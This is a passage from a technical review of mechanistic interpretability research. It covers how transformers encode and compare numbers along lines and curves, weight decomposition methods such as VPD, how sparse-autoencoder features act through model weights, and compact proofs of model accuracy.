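Write E_i for the embedding of the number i and U_j for the output vector of the answer j. When attention settles on a single number, the model has to meet two conditions. From any number q in the sequence, the maximum m must get a higher score than every smaller number k, and the output must then name m:

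E_q · E_m > E_q · E_k

E_m · U_m > E_m · U_j for every other answer j

Because a number can also attend to itself, the first condition requires E_q · E_m to exceed E_q · E_q, the squared length of E_q, whenever q is smaller than m. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the larger number's embedding, E_m, must be longer than E_q.

The researchers then asked which embeddings meet the first condition most cheaply. They fixed E_1 and required each number's score for the next number to exceed its score for itself by a set factor:

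E_i · E_(i+1) ≥ κ_i ‖E_i‖², with κ_i > 1

They proved that the embeddings with the smallest total squared length are

E_i = a_i p

where p is a fixed direction and a_i rises with i. All the numbers lie on a single ray from the origin, and their order is encoded entirely in their distance along it. The distances can grow fast. With κ_i = 1.01 throughout, the embedding for 1,000 would be about 20,750 times as long as the one for 1. In practice the growth can be slower, because longer embeddings need a smaller factor to produce the same attention.

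However, a linear readout without bias terms (constants added to the logits) cannot name the maximum from a ray. The logit for answer j is a_i (p · U_j), so changing the number multiplies every logit by the same positive amount. Suppose p · U_j is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 for the answers 1, 2 and 3. The logits are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 when a_i = 1, and 1.5, 2.7 and 2.1 when a_i = 3, so the model answers 2 in both cases.

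The embeddings therefore need a part off the ray, but it does not have to be curved. Hindupur and colleagues give an example in which every number has the same second coordinate:

E_i = (a_i, 1) and U_j = (2a_j, −a_j²)

The logit for j is then a_i² − (a_i − a_j)², which is highest when j = i. These points lie on a straight line that does not pass through the origin, and the constant coordinate acts as a bias.

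The trained embeddings were still curved, even when the researchers changed the readout so that it could have decoded numbers on a ray. The need to name the number therefore doesn't explain the curve in that case. The researchers point to a pattern like the one behind the circle of months. Off the main direction, the similarity between two numbers depends mostly on how far apart they are, at least below about 800. The researchers don't know how training produces this pattern.

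### Changing a number's rank without changing its name

The third theorem says when the two parts can work separately. If r is the part of each embedding perpendicular to p, the position along p decides which number wins whenever

a_q(a_m − a_k) > |r_q · (r_m − r_k)|

For p, the researchers used the first principal component of the trained embeddings, which explains about 70% of their variance. They call the part along p the order component and the rest the readout component. The condition held for 99.25% of combinations of q, m and k, but for only about 45% of those where m and k were neighbours. The near-perfect probe described earlier pointed in a different direction from p, with a cosine similarity of 0.216.

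The patches described at the start of the report tested these roles. For example, suppose 300 gets the order component of 800 and the next number is 500. If the patch changes only order, the model should keep answering 300 instead of switching to 500. It kept the earlier number at 40% of the relevant positions. Copying the readout component mostly changed the name instead.

The effect on order was larger in another test. The researchers replaced a new maximum with a decoy that was 10 less than the previous maximum, then gave the decoy the order component of the number it had replaced. The model wrongly named the decoy as the maximum in 87% of cases. Patching other directions transferred neither order nor identity, but those patches were much smaller, so this control is weak.

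### Crystal and clay

Hindupur and colleagues use these results to distinguish two views of manifolds. On the "crystal" view, the manifold is one object, and an intervention has to preserve its shape. The aligned curves in Haiku and steering along manifolds both encourage this view. On the "clay" view, a manifold has parts that do different jobs, and researchers can change one part without preserving the whole.

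The running-maximum model clearly fits the clay view. A vector with the order component of 800 and the readout component of 300 is not the embedding of any number, but the model often treats it as 300 while ranking it above 500. Qwen2.5-7B partly supports this view, because patches along straight directions push its activations off the curve and still change the answer predictably. It provides less evidence that the rest of the curve stores the number's identity, because the model can get the digits of its answer from the number's position in the prompt and may not need the rest of the curve for that.

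The researchers accept that both views can be right, but about different operations. Their variants of the running-maximum model suggest that the operation helps determine the geometry. When they replaced dot products in attention with distances, each number's highest attention score was with itself, so attention could no longer directly pick out a larger number. The dominant order direction disappeared, and the first principal component explained only 2.7% of the variance. The model still reached 96.3% accuracy by some other method.

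### Does comparison need curvature?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension would not be enough for Haiku to detect the end of a line, because attention would multiply the character count by the line width and neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart.

A model can still compare numbers encoded along a straight line, even though the point about multiplication rules out a single dimension. Suppose the count c has the code (c, 1) and the width w has the code (w, 1), where the second coordinate of the width marks the token as a newline. An attention head's weights can then produce the score c − w. With 45 characters on the line, the score is −5 for a width of 50 and −55 for a width of 100, so one threshold works for both. The constant coordinate helps here as it did in naming the maximum. Qwen2.5-7B also uses two dimensions to compare numbers, one for each.

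Curvature is needed when the score has to peak at a particular difference. With the straight codes above, the score for any given width is a linear function of the count, so it cannot rise and then fall. A score of −(c − w)², which expands to 2cw − c² − w², would peak when the count c equals the width w. The code for the count therefore needs a coordinate for c², and the points (1, c, c²) lie on a parabola. The scores of Haiku's boundary heads do peak this way, each at a different distance from the end of the line.

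Neurons are less restricted than attention because they apply a nonlinear function to their input. They can respond to a limited region of a flat plane, as the layer 14 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B do. This difference helps explain why only one of the two models needs a curve, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the running-maximum model also compares numbers with attention and does so mostly along a line.

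| Comparison | Values | What compares them | Geometry it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 1 to 1,000 | Attention | Mostly one direction |
| Larger of two numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 10 to 99 | Neurons | A plane |
| Character count and line width, Haiku | Up to 150 | Attention | Two aligned curves |
| Space left and next word, Haiku | Up to 15 | Not traced | Two nearly perpendicular, slightly curved codes |

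The information the task requires about the two numbers seems to matter more. Picking a maximum requires only their order, so a score that increases with the number is enough. To break a line correctly, Haiku needs the number of characters left, because a 3-letter word may fit where an 8-letter word does not.

A compressed number line would make it harder to compute the difference between two numbers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found that distances between number activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follow the numbers' logarithms better than the numbers themselves. Subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of the numbers' ratio, so the result is the same for a line with 45 of 50 characters as for a line with 135 of 150. Both are 90% full, but the first has 5 characters left and the second has 15. Logarithms still work for finding the larger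 number because they preserve order.

The stronger argument for a curve is that it can separate neighbouring numbers better than a line. The running-maximum model, which uses a line, had trouble telling them apart. When the input was two neighbouring numbers with the larger one first, the model was right only 56% of the time, and it gave the smaller number in 99% of its errors. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that flatter codes may be enough for Haiku's last step because the values there cover a smaller range.

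The contrast is unlikely to be just a difference between models, because Haiku lines up strongly curved codes for one comparison and, much like Qwen2.5-7B, places two flatter codes at nearly right angles for the other.

It is still unclear how Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers that are close together. Its local neurons may provide the resolution that Haiku gets from a curve, since the neurons and the curve both divide the range into overlapping pieces. Researchers could check by patching the plane on pairs such as 47 and 48 and scoring the second digit of the answer. If the patches still worked, straight directions would be precise enough for this task. If they failed, the model might be using the rest of the curve, or the digits themselves, to compare close numbers.

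## Starting from the weights instead of the activations

The clearest accounts of an operation so far have relied on weights, as with the offsets that align two curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads and the 28 neurons that write sums in Llama 3.1 8B. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should begin with the weights, because the weights and nonlinearities carry out the computation and activations are its results. In the strongest version of this view, a manifold is a by-product, the pattern we get when we run many inputs through the same weights and plot the activations.

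They also object to the tools researchers use to trace circuits through features. A transcoder, for example, is a separate network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large dictionary of features. It is wider than the layer it replaces and often has a different nonlinear function, so it can compute things the layer cannot. At the extreme, it could memorise the right output for every training input and reveal nothing about how the model works. Edits to a transcoder also don't translate easily into edits to the model's own weights.

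### Splitting weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), stays within the original architecture. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. A matrix can have more parts than dimensions, and a remainder makes up any difference between their sum and W. The parts have to meet four conditions:

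- Together with the remainder, they add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- The parts that an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the model's output.
- Each part does as little as possible.

To judge which parts the model needs to process an input, the researchers train a second network that takes the model's activations and gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. They then multiply each part by a number between g and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays the same and a part with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Training penalises high importances and any change in the model's predictions. The researchers draw some of the multipliers at random and use gradient ascent to choose others that change the predictions as much as possible.

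Removing all the unneeded parts together is too weak a test. For example, suppose a matrix copies a weekday's position on a circle. Two parts can do this, one for each coordinate, and most days need both. Seven parts, one for each day, would look more economical because each day needs only one. The part that reads and writes along Tuesday's direction reproduces Tuesday when the other six are removed. But with all seven parts on, the output is 3.5 times too long. The third condition therefore rules out the seven-part solution, which resembles how an SAE can shatter a manifold.

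For the fourth condition, the method adds another penalty, which is slightly larger for one part that matters on half of all tokens than for two parts combined that each matter on a quarter. This discourages merging two unrelated jobs into one part.

### What the parts look like in a language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts across its 24 weight matrices, but only 9,972 were used, with an average of 205 needed per token. The next table shows how well the parts reproduce the model without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

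| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The third condition is only partly met. The KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging strengths, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Perfect robustness may be an unrealistic requirement, because a search can combine tiny effects from many circuits that the model is barely using. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

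VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both had matched training objectives. The methods differed more clearly when allowed more parts. Across an eightfold range of capacity, VPD kept using 6,500 to 7,000 parts, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The model's weights evidently limit how finely VPD can divide them.

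VPD can also decompose attention without treating each head as a unit. In layer 1, one query part and one key part together direct several heads' attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of those heads.

### Circuits that work for the wrong reason

The case study most relevant to circuit tracing uses the prompt "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next token. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce this prediction. Six were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. Some carry to the next token the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun.

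The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they leave out most of what the model uses to suppress alternatives. When the search could switch other parts on at damaging strengths, the probability fell below 0.0005. Even with a set of 150 parts chosen to withstand such a search, the probability fell to 0.443.

A second prompt, "< u , v", allows a check against the original model, which gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing certain layer 1 attention parts from the model lowered this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the 158-part circuit for this prompt lowered the probability to 0.021 under damaging strengths, the more demanding test, but left it near 1 under the usual test, in which only the circuit's own parts were active. Only the more demanding test predicted how the removal would affect the original model.

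The researchers also changed the output of a single part of the model to make it end emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional small add-on to the weights, fine-tuned on 947 examples, did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case.

The circuits found with VPD still don't give an algorithm. They link parts by gradients, which measure how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt but not what function relates them, so nobody could compute the model's answer from the graph alone. Feature-based circuit tracing has the same limitation. VPD improves on it mainly by using pieces of the model's own weights as nodes.

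### What a feature does once it is active

Weights can also help explain features that researchers have already found. Labels for SAE features usually come from the text that activates them, so they leave out the features' effects on later computation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's read and write directions by the model's weights, without running the model on text. They use the results to predict which input tokens will activate the feature, which output tokens it will promote, and how it will change the next layer's queries and keys.

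In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on cut-offs that the researchers set by inspection. They tested the predictions by switching features off in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. This changed the logit of the predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 when they switched off similar features without a coherent group.

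Other features mainly affect where the model attends. Removing features identified from the weights as specialised queries changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, by the median, as removing comparable features. A label based on the text that activates such a feature could be accurate but omit its main effect.

The method covers only the direct routes from a feature to the next attention layer and to the output, so it cannot show what MLP neurons do with the feature. It also relies on features from an autoencoder trained on activations. Liu and Deng therefore present the two approaches as ways to answer "different halves of the same question".

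Whole attention heads are harder to identify from weights. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens. Heads whose matrices change less tend to behave more like induction heads (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74 in four models). In Mistral 7B, however, the ten strongest induction heads were spread over the lowest 30% of scores, so the measure narrows the set of candidates but can't identify induction heads on its own. Bento describes it as measuring what a head can do rather than what it does on a given input.

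### Turning an explanation into a proof

The researchers discussed so far tested explanations on samples of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets the stricter standard that an explanation should help to prove how accurate a model is on all its inputs.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, almost regardless of which number the head attends from. In 40, 38, 38 and 38, the 40 gets about 80% of the attention, but in 40, 39, 39 and 39 it gets only 53%.

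A proof starts with a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular model then gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the calculation takes.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
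|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The separation of attention, copying and the direct path to the output | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also, that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The first proof checks every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. The second takes about four million times fewer operations, because knowing how the model's parts combine makes it possible to cover most inputs by checking sequences with at most three different numbers. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

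The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose two terms in a logit depend on the same number. They are 5 and 0 for one value of that number and 0 and 5 for another, so their sum is always 5. A proof that finds the minimum of each term separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0. Gross and colleagues regrouped such terms in a way that kept most of the shared dependence together. Without this regrouping, the third proof was about the same length but guaranteed only 34.9%.

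Better explanations should therefore allow shorter proofs or tighter guarantees, and the researchers found some evidence for both. Some of their proofs treat the head's QK matrix as a single pair of read directions. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose matrix was closer to being one such pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

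### Why proofs are hard to scale

The same worst-case assumption makes it difficult to prove guarantees for larger models. The QK matrix is a product of several matrices, and approximating the product as a whole leaves only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. In practice the errors mostly don't accumulate, but there may be no short explanation for this. A deep model has many more places where this problem can arise, and it also has MLP neurons and layer normalisation, which these transformers lacked.

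Later work has handled larger models by proving weaker guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits in small vision models and proves that they agree with the full model throughout a region around chosen inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and Gross and colleagues' have remained limited to small models.

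In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since applied a local guarantee to GPT-2 small. Earlier research had identified two heads in its first layer that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues considered tiny changes to the token embeddings, well under a tenth of the distance to the nearest other token. They could guarantee that the head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. Their results for deeper layers are weaker than a full proof because they rely on sampled estimates of the error plus a safety margin.

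*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) also supports the complaint about replacement networks. Ladner and Althoff changed one word in a sentence to a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Averaged over layers, the overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across five small language models, where 1 means the two sets are identical. They also computed bounds on how far SAEs and transcoders can differ from the parts of GPT-2 they replace, and the gap grew in later layers. Training an SAE against these bounds reduced the worst-case gap by about 90%.

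Unstable features can come from the model as well as the SAE. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the synonym replacements. Even the retrained SAE provably kept only two or three of its top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff had to verify each layer separately, because their tools cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. Gross and colleagues guaranteed the accuracy of their small transformers over all inputs, but none of this newer work does so for a language model.

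### Whether the weights are enough

The Goodfire researchers who found Llama's addition neurons offer an argument against starting from weights. They say they would not have discovered the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers on circles. Their method supports this, since they picked the 28 neurons using a subspace they had already found by intervening on activations. Without the idea of a circle of period 5, a neuron that responds to every fifth hour would have been hard to recognize as part of the mechanism.

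How someone made a discovery doesn't determine what the explanation must contain. A good enough decomposition of the weights might have led to the same neurons, but this remains untested. VPD has worked on a model less than a hundredth of Llama's size, and none of the published case studies involves a variable encoded along a curve.

There is also a reason to expect that a list of parts would not be enough for such a variable. Suppose a head's weights rotate a circle by 10 degrees, as when Haiku slides one curve along another. We can split that rotation into two parts by choosing any two perpendicular directions to read:

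R = (Rv₁)v₁ᵀ + (Rv₂)v₂ᵀ

Every choice of parts gives the same matrix, and little in the method favors one choice over another, so the individual parts are largely arbitrary. The angle is 10 degrees whichever parts are chosen, so these weights are most naturally described geometrically. The maximum-finding transformers are similar, since their shorter proofs depend on attention ordering the numbers along a single direction.

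Weight-based methods also depend on activations more than the argument for them suggests. VPD computes its importances with a network that takes activations as input, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the parts by looking at the text where they matter. This dependence is hard to avoid. A matrix determines an output for every possible input vector, but a model produces only some of those vectors, and we need to know which ones to tell which of the matrix's possible effects ever occur.

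The two approaches differ on tools, particularly on whether it is safe to look for a circuit in a replacement network, but they mostly explain different parts of a computation. Activations show which values the variable takes and how they are arranged, and the weights show what the model does to that arrangement. One could directly test how much the weights explain on their own by decomposing layer 18 of Llama without specifying any periods and checking whether the parts for addition still fall into groups with periods of 2, 5 and 10.
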